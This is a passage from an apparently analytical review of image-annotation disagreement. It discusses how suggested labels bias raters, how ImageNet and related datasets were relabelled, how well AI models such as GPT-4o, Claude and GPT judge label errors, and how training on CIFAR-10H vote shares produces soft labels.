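The two alphas also cover different pairs. The 0.47 includes the pairs that Parrish and colleagues left out of the machine question, many of them presumably easy. Adding easy pictures, both with and without the thing named, generally raises alpha even if raters judge the difficult ones no more consistently. A fair comparison would calculate alpha for the direct question on the same 8,325 pairs.

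The machine question is also easier to misread. If the machine predicts that there is no bird and a rater can see one, the rater has to answer "no" to report that a bird is present. In a collection with equal numbers of yes and no votes, randomly reversing one vote in ten by mistake would lower alpha from 0.47 to about 0.30. Such slips would rarely reverse a strong majority, which fits the 15 complete reversals, but there is no direct evidence of how often they happened.

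### The pull of a suggested answer

Raters who answered the machine question had seen the machine's answer, and this may have influenced them. Parrish and colleagues didn't tell them how the machine had made its predictions, to avoid biasing them for or against it, but raters can still default to an answer they are shown.

In five of the six randomly chosen examples, the votes moved toward the machine's answer. For one picture, 16% of raters answered yes to "canoe" on the direct question, but 71% did after seeing that the machine had reported a canoe. In the sixth example, the share of yes votes for "bird" rose from 32% to 93% although the machine had answered no. (The published table gives the machine's answer as yes, but the preprint gives it as no, and the text of both versions says the change contradicted the machine.) These examples show that raters could move toward or away from the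 machine's answer, but not how often each happened, and the main comparison does not separate the pairs by the machine's answer.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured the effect of a suggestion more directly. At least 11 people assigned each object in a picture to a class, such as a type of vehicle or animal, with one class already proposed. For a smaller set of objects, they also collected answers without a proposal. The table shows how much proposing a class raised its average share of the votes.

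| Collection | Change in votes for the proposed class |
|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen objects | +16.8 percentage points |
| Pascal VOC, everyday scenes | +7.0 |
| Cityscapes, street scenes | +6.1 |
| COCO, animals | +4.5 |
| KITTI, street scenes | −1.8 |

Suggested labels can influence raters even when they come from people who marked the objects earlier rather than from a machine. Penquitt and colleagues attribute the differences between image collections to how ambiguous the objects looked and how distinct the classes were. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023) also found that proposed labels shifted the votes in several collections, and calls this the default effect.

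A statistical adjustment can partly correct the bias afterwards. Penquitt and colleagues used one that reduced the excess votes from 16.8 to 7.2 points for kitchen objects and from 7.0 to 3.2 points for Pascal VOC. This kind of correction needs some votes collected without a suggestion, to measure the bias.

In CATS4ML, even the direct question suggested a label, because it named one and no alternatives. The machine question also suggested an answer. A default effect could therefore have influenced both panels, in different ways.

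The follow-up question may also have mattered. Raters who judged the machine wrong had to pick a reason, while those who judged it right could select "N/A". In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people in the United States checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure.

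Those participants rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. Their accuracy was about the same as the others' (68% compared with 66%) because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. Picking a reason from a menu is less work than finding a number in a table, so the effect in CATS4ML may have been smaller. The effect would have pushed raters toward the machine's answer, whether yes or no.

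### One label at a time

Raters' answers also depend on how many labels they see. In the ImageNet experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, raters accepted fewer labels when they could compare them.

The researchers first repeated ImageNet's original task, using grids of 48 pictures with one label per grid. Nine people worked on each grid. At least five pictures in each grid were controls that already had that label in ImageNet, and the researchers discarded the work of people who missed too many of them. Each picture appeared in about 14 grids, once for each possible label.

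For more than 70% of the 10,000 pictures, raters selected some other label at least half as often as the official one. Pictures with several objects explain only part of this. Even pictures in which later raters saw a single object often had as many as ten labels that at least two people had accepted for it. Most of those labels must have been wrong, since a dog, for example, can't belong to ten breeds.

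Tsipras and colleagues then showed 6,761 of the pictures to another nine raters each, with a short list of the most likely labels. They left out pictures for which the official label was clearly the favourite and 150 for which nobody had accepted it. The raters ticked every label that applied, but only one per object, and guessed if they could not decide. They also named the main object. This time, far fewer labels were chosen by at least two raters.

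Part of this drop follows from the instructions. If nine people each name one main object, at most four labels can get two or more votes, but in the grid task all nine could accept all 14 labels. The experiment therefore shows that asking for one label hides conflicts between labels, but it doesn't show that raters became better at telling dog breeds apart. Their most common choice for the main object matched ImageNet's label on only about 80% of the pictures, even though that label was always on the list.

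Some of the confusion came from the labels themselves. ImageNet has separate classes called "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit", and the Wikipedia links for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer" overlapped. Even better raters could not have reliably distinguished these classes using the information they received.

Raters who are asked about one label at a time tend to accept too many closely related labels. When they pick from a short list, the result depends on who or what chose the alternatives. In the audit by Northcutt and colleagues, for example, workers labelled a camel spider "scorpion".

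Instructions can also prevent disagreement. Tsipras and colleagues told raters in the grid task to select only photographs, not drawings or paintings. Under that rule, the correct answer for the bird drawing that divided American and Indian raters in CATS4ML would have been no.

### Raters in three countries

Parrish and colleagues collected each rater's country but no other personal information. They measured agreement within each country using alpha, and agreement between countries using cross-replication reliability, the corresponding measure for two groups.

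| Raters compared | Direct question | Machine question |
|---|---|---|
| Within India | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Within the United States | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Within Canada | 0.38 | No Canadian raters |
| India and the United States | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| India and Canada | 0.47 | No Canadian raters |
| United States and Canada | 0.51 | No Canadian raters |
| All raters | 0.47 | 0.20 |

(The published paper gives the American figure for the direct question as 0.5739, identical to India's. The preprint has 0.5349, which is more likely to be right.)

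Parrish and colleagues conclude that country affected how raters labelled images, but the figures for the direct question are weak evidence for this. Indian and American raters agreed with each other about as well as raters within each country did. Adjusted for the disagreement within each country, as Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo did for facial expressions, agreement is 0.98 between India and the United States and 1.00 between India and Canada. The countries' average answers may therefore follow almost the same pattern.

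For the United States and Canada, the result is 1.13, above the theoretical maximum of 1, because Canadians agreed more with Americans than with one another. A possible explanation is that only five Canadians took part, so the same people judged nearly every pair. One person with unusual habits would appear in four of the ten possible pairings of Canadians but only a fifth of the Canadian-American pairings. Canada's 0.38 may therefore reflect the habits of one or two people rather than those of Canadians in general.

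Similar overall patterns do not rule out real differences over particular kinds of picture. The bird drawing is one example. In another, most American raters accepted a picture as a bird, most Canadians rejected it and every Indian rater was unsure. But Parrish and colleagues chose these examples from pictures on which the countries had differed, so the examples do not show how common such differences were. With only five to seven raters per country, some large gaps will also appear by chance. The American percentages are puzzling too, because the plan was for seven raters per pair, and 92% is not a possible share of seven.

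The adjusted agreement between India and the United States was lower on the machine question, at about 0.85. The wording could have brought out a difference between the countries, but the raters were also different people judging a harder set of pairs. Agreement among American raters fell from 0.53 to 0.13, much further than among Indian raters, so American raters do not have a fixed level of consistency.

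A rater's country is at best a rough proxy for the things that might influence their vote. It can indicate whether they are likely to know about Thanksgiving, or what a word means where they live. Parrish and colleagues mention "robin", which some people in Britain call a redbreast. But raters from the same country can differ in age, region and first language, and in this study country may have coincided with differences in how the rater pools were trained or managed. All the raters were professionals with experience of labelling, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble other people in their own countries.

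Raters' attitudes can matter more than their demographic categories. About 1,200 of the participants in the study by Beck and colleagues had completed a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view of AI missed more of its errors and were less accurate, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex and ethnicity. The task used numbers in tables rather than images, and experts had checked the answers. Attitudes to AI could also have influenced the CATS4ML raters who judged a machine's answers, but nobody asked them about those attitudes.

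### Telling a careless rater from a difficult picture

The three causes are hard to separate because each can look like another. A rater who often disagrees with colleagues may be careless or may have received the hardest images. Similarly, raters may split on an image because it is ambiguous or because two of them were careless.

*CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) scores workers, items and answer categories together, starting with perfect scores for all of them. It then calculates how well each worker agrees with the others, giving more weight to clear items and categories. It also calculates how clear each item is, giving more weight to reliable workers. It repeats these calculations until the scores settle.

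Suppose a rater's answers match the rest of the panel fully on a sparrow and only 20% on a roast chicken, and the clarity scores of the two pictures are 0.9 and 0.3. A simple average would give the rater 60%. Weighted by clarity, the score is (0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2) / 1.2 = 80%. Someone with the opposite record, who disagrees about the sparrow and agrees about the chicken, gets only 40%. (The full method multiplies this score by another one, for agreement with individual workers.)

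This avoids blaming raters for difficult pictures, but it still treats agreement as a sign of quality. If one rater counts drawings as birds and the others do not, that rater's score will fall however carefully they work. The earlier version by Aroyo and Welty therefore marked raters as low quality only if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other rater. That rule can spare raters who share a minority understanding of a word, as long as the panel includes more than one of them.

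## Crowd workers, specialists and AI models as judges

A rater who often disagrees with the others may be careless, or may be the only one who knows the subject. A clear photograph of a snake can leave twenty crowd workers guessing, although a reptile specialist could name the species at once. The photograph shows enough to identify the snake, so it isn't ambiguous; the crowd workers just don't know what to look for. A photograph is ambiguous only if better-informed raters still disagree about it.

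Votes alone can't separate the two cases. If the raters all share a mistake, the votes don't even show that there is a problem.

### When the whole crowd is wrong

In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick had specialists check ImageNet's wild animals, which make up 269 of its 1,000 classes. They recruited 20 experts on particular groups of animals. Two postdoctoral researchers and a zoo keeper, for example, judged the primates. For each of the 13,450 wildlife pictures in the validation set, specialists answered yes, no or maybe when asked if the label was right. The work cost almost $10,000, with a target rate of about $50 an hour.

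One to three specialists independently judged each picture, and the majority answer decided whether the label stayed. A tie kept the label, so one yes was enough for fish and most mammals, which had two judges.

Even so, 12.3% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. In 16 classes, at least half the pictures showed something else. The mistakes followed patterns:

| Label | Labels wrong | What the wrong pictures mostly show |
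|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% | Domestic ferrets, photographed indoors |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species |
| Goldfinch (the European species) | 90% | American goldfinches |
| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves |
| Crane | 22% | Herons and egrets |

The kit fox is a species, but "kit" is also a word for any young fox. If a photographer captions a picture of a fox cub "kit", the picture is likely to turn up in a search for "kit fox". A worker who sees it next to the label "kit fox" then has good reason to accept the label. The caption, the search result and the worker's vote can therefore all agree because of the same misunderstanding, without independently confirming the label.

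ImageNet kept only pictures that a convincing majority of workers had accepted, so most of the workers who saw these cubs must have said yes. The 66% rule in CATS4ML would have counted such votes as a clear yes, and the Dawid–Skene method would have raised its accuracy estimates for the workers who cast them.

The specialists could not settle everything. Two of them tried to identify the species in every bird picture and succeeded for 86.8%. The other pictures either did not show the necessary features or showed birds that nobody can identify from a picture alone. Another specialist pointed out that "cricket" can mean one family of insects or a much larger group that includes katydids, which people in Britain call bush-crickets. This specialist could identify the insects in the pictures but needed somebody to decide which meaning the label had.

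Expertise matters less for everyday objects. When Penquitt and colleagues relabelled cars, cups and other common things, they had experienced annotators review a random sample of the crowd's work. The crowd's vote shares roughly followed the reviewers' judgments. Classes that the reviewers thought clearly fitted had received 74% to 84% of the votes on average, depending on the image collection, while those they thought did not fit had received 17% to 29%. But collecting at least 11 votes per object did not reduce the share of wrong classes, which was 3.0% to 4.4% in the new labels and 1.4% to 3.9% in the original ones, a difference within the margin of error. The relabelling mainly helped by finding objects that the original annotators had missed.

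### ReImageNet: training the raters

Specialists for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would be hard to find. Volkov and colleagues instead trained seven non-specialists to relabel the whole validation set for the ReImageNet project. The annotators were 16 to 50 years old and included dog and car enthusiasts, who got classes they knew about where possible. The project did not rely on majority votes, which cannot correct mistakes that raters share.

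The team divided the classes into 97 groups of related things so that an annotator could learn to tell similar classes apart. Before labelling anything, the annotator looked through the pictures in each class, consulted references such as iNaturalist (a site with expert-verified wildlife photographs) and wrote a working definition in a shared table. ImageNet's original procedure had started from the definitions instead. The class "ear, spike, capitulum", for example, officially refers to ears of grain, but nearly all its pictures show corn.

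The annotators then drew a box around each object and labelled it. They could see up to five boxes proposed by one model and the 20 most likely labels from another, with example pictures for each label. They could also mark an object "not sure" and return to it later. Now and then, the team secretly gave several annotators the same pictures and compared their answers.

Volkov and colleagues had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but new problems kept turning up. They first asked annotators to label every visible object, then found that the labels depended on how hard each annotator had looked for things a few dozen pixels wide. They changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first sight, and added tags for special cases such as toys, drawings and reflections. Because the rules had changed, the annotators began a second pass through the pictures they had already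 labelled, which was still under way when the team published its results.

The published counts for the 50,000 pictures break down as follows:

| What the annotators found | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class, the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One class, not the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, none of them the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
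| No ImageNet class at all | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows add up to 6,036 wrong labels, or about 12%. A third of the pictures (33.3%) are multi-label images, and in 92% of those the original label is correct but incomplete. Earlier relabelling projects found several classes in only 11% to 22% of pictures. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to their more exhaustive search.

The 12% does not confirm the ecologists' 12.3%, because the two projects measured different things. The ecologists checked wildlife pictures against the original class names, while the ReImageNet team preferred to rename a class if its pictures did not match its name. Kisel and colleagues, from the same research group, give the black-footed ferret as an example. After an expert relabelled four classes from the weasel family, the black-footed ferret class became "domestic ferret". At least 40 of its 50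 pictures then had the right label, although the ecologists had rejected almost all of them. Neither count is mistaken, because an error rate depends on whether a project corrects the label or the class definition.

Comparing ReImageNet with ReaL, a relabelling project from 2020, gives a sense of how firm the individual verdicts are. ReaL's raters accepted or rejected labels that models had proposed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the two projects on 48,912 pictures and found that they agreed 86% of the time on whether the original label was right. But both rejected the label for only 3,008 pictures, while ReImageNet alone rejected 2,402 and ReaL alone rejected 4,448, which gives an alpha of about 0.39. Different rules explain some of the disagreement, but one careful project often accepts a label that another rejects.

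### Do people and a model together beat either alone?

Volkov and colleagues conclude that a multimodal model labels pictures better than untrained crowd workers, and that people working with such a model do better than either. The first claim is plausible, but ReImageNet had no crowd workers to compare the model with. The project's paper cites a study in which ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers at classifying text, not pictures.

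The evidence for the second claim comes from a case study by Kisel and colleagues. Annotators had relabelled 31,250 pictures from 625 classes, leaving out most wildlife. Annotators then looked again at the 2,972 pictures whose new labels contradicted the original one. For each picture, they saw four answers in random order, without knowing where they came from: the original label, the new labels, and the answers of two models, SigLIP 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024.

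GPT-4o had disagreed with the new labels on about 1,520 of these pictures. The published totals imply these outcomes:

| Result of the second look | New labels had one class (about 990 pictures) | New labels had several classes (about 530 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer replaced the new label | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| The annotators combined the two | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| They kept some or all of the new labels and added nothing from GPT-4o | 30.9% | 47.5% |
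| They chose neither | 16.5% | 3.0% |

The annotators therefore accepted GPT-4o's answer, alone or in combination, in about half of the disputed cases (52.6% and 49.5%). Across both groups, they stood by at least part of their earlier answer in about 37% of cases and rejected both answers in another 12%. Volkov and colleagues are thus too generous to the annotators when they write that the annotators had been right and the model wrong in the other half of cases.

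This is good evidence that the model can find mistakes made by trained people, but weak evidence that people and the model work best together. Nobody compared people alone, the model alone and the two together against an independent standard. The final labels came from people who had seen the model's answer, so the combination was in effect judged against labels it had produced. No group of annotators rechecked the labels without suggestions, so some of the corrections might have happened anyway. The cases in which annotators chose neither answer suggest this.

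The disputed pictures were also only about 5% of those relabelled, and they were unusually difficult. Untrained people most need help with the wildlife that the study left out, and the model may not be able to give it. On 159 pictures of animals from the weasel family, GPT-4o matched the expert's labels 84% of the time, but it recognised only five of the 28 polecats. Domestic ferrets descend from polecats and look very much like them, so an annotator without special knowledge could hardly have corrected its mistakes.

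In one ReImageNet case, outside information settled what the label should be. A snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" turned out to be a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost identical. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

### Two AI models check the labels

Guo tested whether two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, could check labels without people. Each model received a picture, its label with a dictionary definition, and up to four alternative labels that image classifiers had proposed. It then had to give one of four answers: the label was correct, the label was wrong, no ImageNet class was present, or the picture was unclear. Guo flagged a label only if both models rejected it.

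The results are given as precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong labels that the judges flag. Guo used ReImageNet as the standard where it was available. For other pictures, a volunteer judged the labels without seeing any model's answer.

| Pictures | Number | Labels wrong | Precision | Recall | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, chosen at random | 292 | 11% | 0.68 | 0.47 | ReImageNet |
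| ImageNet, chosen because classifiers failed on them | 486 | 50% | 0.86 | 0.68 | ReImageNet |
| ImageNet-Hard, pictures from ImageNet | 301 | 32% | 0.76 | 0.40 | ReImageNet |
| ImageNet-Hard, sketches and other sources | 143 | 41% | 0.84 | 0.65 | One volunteer |
| ImageNet-A | 140 | 10% | 0.33 | 0.07 | One volunteer |

(ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A are test sets built from pictures that classifiers got wrong, which Guo found are much more likely than others to have wrong labels.)

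On the random pictures, the judges flagged about 22 labels, of which 15 were wrong, and missed 17 other wrong labels. With so few errors in the sample, the true recall could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.65. Precision was higher on the pictures that classifiers had failed on because half of those labels were wrong, so a flag was more likely to land on a real error. The higher precision doesn't mean that the judges were more careful there, since they flagged about 12% of the correct labels in that group, compared with 3% in the random group.

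ReImageNet is also an imperfect standard. When Guo scored ReaL's human verdicts against it in the same way, the verdicts had a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.56 on the random pictures, and 0.68 and 0.81 on the selected ones. The AI judges found fewer of the labels that ReImageNet rejects but raised fewer false alarms. By this measure, they agreed with ReImageNet about as well as ReaL's human raters did. Some of the AI judges' apparent mistakes are probably disagreements about small objects or class boundaries.

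That explanation is less convincing for ImageNet-A, where the volunteer found 14 wrong labels and the judges found only one of them. In Guo's earlier test on pictures with known answers, the volunteer missed four of 14 wrong labels but never rejected a correct one, so most of the 14 errors in ImageNet-A are probably real. With such a small sample, the judges' true recall could be as high as about 0.3, but even that would be poor. People had already selected clear photographs when they built ImageNet-A, which may have removed the obvious errors and left mainly those that are easy to overlook, though Guo did not test this possibility.

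### What this means for replacing raters

AI judges are already useful for deciding which labels people should check first. In the selected group, where half the labels were wrong, about six in seven of the flagged labels were wrong. But a label that isn't flagged may still be wrong. In the random sample, about 6% of the unflagged labels were wrong, compared with 11% of all labels before the check. In the selected group, the figure for unflagged labels was about 26%.

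Requiring both judges to reject a label makes flags more trustworthy but misses errors that only one of them notices. On 290 of the selected pictures, Claude found 73% of the wrong labels, GPT found 75%, and both found 66%. Accepting a flag from either judge would therefore have found 82%, with more false alarms. Both judges missed the remaining 18%, compared with about 7% if their misses had been independent, so using a second AI model as a check helps less than it seems to.

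If the aim is only to estimate how many labels are wrong, researchers can try to correct for the judges' known mistakes:

share wrong = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of correct labels that the judges flag. In a sample of 600 pictures from ImageNet-A, the judges flagged 4.0% of the labels. With the rates from the random ImageNet pictures, the formula gives (4.0 − 2.7) / (47 − 2.7), or about 3% wrong. With the rates from the selected pictures, the false alarm rate is higher than 4.0%, so the estimate falls to zero. Judging by the volunteer's labels, the true figure is about 10%. The formula is sound, but the judges' error rates on one kind of picture did not hold for another. A team that wants to use AI judges on a new collection therefore still needs people to label a sample of it.

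The people who check the judges also need to know the subject. If crowd workers had checked the judges on pictures of kit foxes, they would have marked a judge wrong for correctly rejecting a picture of a fox cub.

### Suggestions that steer people

A compromise is to let a model suggest labels and leave the decision to people. Kisel and colleagues found that showing annotators a model's 20 most likely labels prevented many of the omissions in the original ImageNet labels. But Penquitt and colleagues and *Label Smarter, Not Harder* found that annotators are also more likely to choose a label if a model suggests it.

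People who have just seen a model make several mistakes may accept its next one as readily as anyone else. Beck and colleagues asked participants to check figures taken from company reports, and varied how accurate the suggestions were in the first three tables. This made no difference to how participants handled the next seven.

The AI judges in Guo's study were less sensitive to the options they saw. When Guo hid the proposed alternatives for 146 pictures, the share of labels the judges flagged fell only from 38% to 35%, and precision rose from 0.88 to 0.90. But the judges still saw the label they were checking, so the test does not measure how much that label influenced them.

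Steering is a particular problem when the labels are used to score models. After the second look in the case study, GPT-4o's measured accuracy on the pictures with one class rose from 34% to 55%, because annotators had adopted many of its answers. Some of that rise reflects real corrections, but some may come from people accepting a plausible suggestion, and we can't tell from the accuracy figure how much is due to each. Kisel and colleagues hid which answer came from the AI. This prevents people from deferring to an answer because an AI gave it, but they still see an answer they might not have thought of themselves.

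Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that suggestions may have influenced their annotators. In the second pass, multimodal models supply the suggestions, and an annotator can accept a proposed box with a click. Withholding the suggestions for a random share of the pictures would show how many of the accepted labels annotators would have chosen without them.

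## When disagreement carries information

Better-informed raters and better tools remove some disagreement, but careful people who know the subject can still disagree about a picture's label. Researchers have usually treated that disagreement as noise to be averaged away. Like Condorcet's argument, this approach assumes that every picture has one right label.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) lists what researchers do when they make this assumption. They combine the votes into one label, ask the raters to discuss an item until they agree, send it to a tie-breaking rater, or leave it out as too hard when agreement is low. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) still describes majority voting and adjudication as standard practice in language processing.

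Ignoring the minority is sometimes reasonable. If two of 50 raters label a sharp photograph of a cat as a dog, they probably made a mistake, and a majority vote loses nothing by discarding their labels.

### The case for keeping the votes

Aroyo and Welty took the opposite view in 2015, writing that "disagreement is not noise but signal". Their case depends on three premises:

1. Votes vary systematically with the item, so another panel would divide over it in a similar way.
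2. The variation predicts something worth knowing, such as how other people will answer or where a machine should be less confident.
3. Replacing the votes with a single label discards that information.

The last premise is true almost by definition, since the majority label alone doesn't show how the raters' votes split. Losing the split matters only if it carries information.

There is good evidence that votes vary with the picture. In CATS4ML, the image-label pair accounted for roughly half of the variation in answers to the direct question. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites Gurari and Grauman, who showed that a model can predict whether annotators will agree. It could not do so if disagreement came only from random slips. But people may also slip more often on cluttered pictures, so predictable disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the label is ambiguous.

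Aroyo and Welty's method, CrowdTruth, keeps the whole pattern of answers. It records each worker's answer as a row of ones and zeros, with one position for each possible answer, and adds the rows together. In their medical data, one sentence received 13 votes for "symptom" and none for anything else. Another received 16 votes spread over eight relations, with five votes for the most popular.

The later version by Dumitrache and colleagues also weights each vote by the rater's quality score. Suppose three raters with scores of 0.9 each accept "bird", and two with scores of 0.6 and 0.3 reject it. The label's score is 2.7 / (2.7 + 0.9) = 0.75. Without weights, it would be 3 / 5 = 0.60.

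Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution of answers settled at about 15 workers per sentence. However, their published comparison added up the answers to 30 sentences, and the total can be stable even when the answers to individual sentences are not. If 60% of people would accept a label, the share who accept it in a panel of 15 has a standard error of 13 percentage points, compared with 22 for a panel of five and 7 for a panel of 50.

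They also object to detailed guidelines, which they found raised agreement without improving quality. One set of guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations are static. Annotators who followed it would agree, but only because the rule forced them to record that Monica Lewinsky was located in Washington, based on a sentence about her getting away from the city.

Aroyo and Welty go further and claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), in a review of research from 2020 to 2025, also call the usual idea of ground truth a fallacy. The three premises don't require such a strong claim. Votes can carry information about a picture and still be wrong about it, as when crowd workers agreed to accept "kit fox" as the label for cubs of another fox species.

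### CIFAR-10H: about 50 votes on every picture

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) tested whether disagreement predicts something useful. They used the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten categories, such as cats, deer and trucks. They collected 511,400 judgments on Mechanical Turk, between 47 and 63 per picture, and called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H.

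Each of the 2,571 participants sorted 200 pictures. An obvious picture appeared every 20 trials, and the team removed 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right.

The team then trained eight designs of neural network, once with the usual single labels and once with the vote shares as soft labels. In both cases, training reduced a penalty called cross-entropy:

*H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*<sub>c</sub> ln *q*<sub>c</sub>

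Here *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of the label that belongs to class *c*, and *q*<sub>c</sub> is the probability the network assigns to that class. With the single label "cat", the penalty is 0.11 if the network assigns "cat" 90% and 2.30 if it assigns 10%. If the votes split 60:40 between "cat" and "dog", a network that predicts 95:5 has a penalty of 1.23. The penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when the network predicts 60:40, so training on vote shares discourages overconfidence.

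Peterson and colleagues tested the networks on other pictures with ordinary single labels. The hardest test, ImageNet-Far, used less typical examples of each class, such as ibexes for "deer" and zebras for "horse". These are averages over the eight designs:

| Test pictures | Accuracy after single labels | Accuracy after vote shares | Cross-entropy after single labels | Cross-entropy after vote shares |
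|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, other pictures | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Training networks on vote shares made them slightly more accurate. The larger benefit was that it made them much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

Perhaps any softening of the labels would have done this. To find out, the team averaged the votes within each class, so that every cat got the same soft label. These class averages record that people confuse cats with dogs more than with trucks, but not which cats look like dogs. The team retrained networks that had already learned from the ordinary CIFAR-10 training pictures. For one design, VGG, the cross-entropies were:

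| Labels used for retraining | Against people's votes on held-out pictures | Against ordinary labels on a new set of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Class averages | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Each picture's own vote shares | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Each picture's own votes helped the network a lot in predicting how people would vote on pictures it had not seen, so the splits were not just random. The votes added only a little to its predictions of ordinary labels, where class averages alone accounted for 0.11 of the total improvement of 0.13. With two other designs, a pre-activation ResNet and PyramidNet, the class averages did slightly better than the pictures' own vote shares. For all three designs, training on single votes drawn at random from each picture's votes did at least as well as training on the class averages.

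CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 by 32 pixels. Peterson and colleagues chose them partly because low resolution makes people's answers vary. Much of the disagreement is presumably about what a blurred shape is, which a sharper photograph would settle. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about pictures like the roast chicken, where everyone can see what is there.

Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023) report in *Annotating Ambiguous Images* that about 78% of CIFAR-10H pictures had at least 95% matching votes. Peterson and colleagues found most of the uncertainty in about 30% of the pictures, so a team could save money by collecting many votes only where the early ones disagree.

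### Soft labels in 2026

Two 2026 studies reused CIFAR-10H with better comparisons. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) repeatedly trained a small network, ResNet-18, on 80% of the pictures and tested it on the rest. They compared training on vote shares with training on the majority label and with two methods that soften labels without using people's votes. The first, label smoothing, moves the same small share of every label to the other classes. The second, mixup, blends pairs of pictures and their labels.

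The last column of the table measures whether the network was uncertain about the same pictures as people. It compares the entropy of the network's answer with the entropy of the votes. Entropy is zero if all votes agree and highest if they are spread evenly.

| Labels used for training | Cross-entropy against people's votes | Accuracy | Correlation with people's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.29 |
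| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 0.553 | 88.2% | 0.25 |
| Vote shares | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.39 |
| One vote drawn at random in each round | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.39 |

Label smoothing made the network less overconfident overall, but its uncertainty matched people's less well than with majority labels. Only the human votes improved the match, so they did more than soften the labels. But mixup gave the highest accuracy, so someone who cares only about predicting the most common answer may not need the votes.

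Drawing one vote at random works because a picture with 60% "cat" votes is labeled "cat" in about six rounds out of ten, so the average penalty is the same as with vote shares. This method did slightly better than vote shares in simulated panels of 5 to 50 raters. With five votes per picture, vote shares gave a cross-entropy of 0.586, well below the 0.728 from majority labels based on all the votes. These two figures came from separate sets of runs, and the results were noisy, so small differences deserve little weight. For example, vote shares did worse with 50 simulated votes per picture (0.563) than with 25 (0.539).

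Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also shuffled the vote shares between pictures, and accuracy fell to 12%, close to guessing. Shuffling can also change a picture's majority label, as when a cat receives a truck's votes, so the drop isn't strong evidence that each picture's exact vote shares matter. A better test would swap votes only between pictures with the same majority label.

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) selected 1,103 CIFAR-10H pictures to cover the range from agreement to strong disagreement. They trained a small classifier on features from an existing vision model, ten times with vote shares and ten times with majority labels. They measured how far the classifier's probabilities were from people's votes using KL divergence, the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the votes. It is zero when the probabilities equal the vote shares, and 0.56 when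 the votes are 60:40 and the classifier's probabilities are 95:5.

Compared with majority labels, vote shares reduced the average KL divergence from 0.596 to 0.406 and raised the correlation with people's uncertainty from 0.35 to 0.49. Accuracy did not change significantly (78.5% with majority labels and 78.1% with vote shares). The paper also covers two text collections and gives the average reduction in KL divergence as 32%, but that figure matches only the image results. The published results give reductions of 13% and 16% for the text collections, so the average across all three collections is about 20%.

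Singh and colleagues conclude that when people legitimately disagree, a classifier should learn the distribution of their votes. Their experiment shows that a classifier can learn to predict how people's votes will split, but it can't establish that this is the right thing to learn, because they used the votes both to train the classifier and to score it. If a confusing interface made people misclick on certain kinds of picture, a classifier could learn to predict those errors too.

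### What else can split a vote

*Deep learning from the crowd* (Sucar, del Burgo and Serrano-Pérez, 2026) lists five causes of disagreement: raters' mistakes, problems with the interface, an imprecise or incomplete set of labels, ambiguity, and items that are hard to judge, such as low-resolution pictures. If a team keeps the raters' votes, its data will include the effects of all five.

Carelessness is a particular problem for small panels. Suppose one rater in ten answers yes or no at random and the others always judge a clear picture correctly. On average, 5% of the votes on clear pictures will be wrong, and a panel of five will split 3:2 on about 2.3% of them. In a collection of 9,800 clear pictures and 200 that really divide people 60:40, about 221 clear pictures and 115 divided ones will produce a 3:2 split. About two thirds of these splits will therefore come from careless raters.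 With 50 raters per picture, this rate of carelessness would almost never make a clear picture look evenly divided.

In some fields, mistakes seem to account for less than half of the disagreement between raters. *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (2017) cites a study of labels for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in which most disagreements concerned cases that are debatable in linguistic theory. The share due to mistakes has to be measured for each task.

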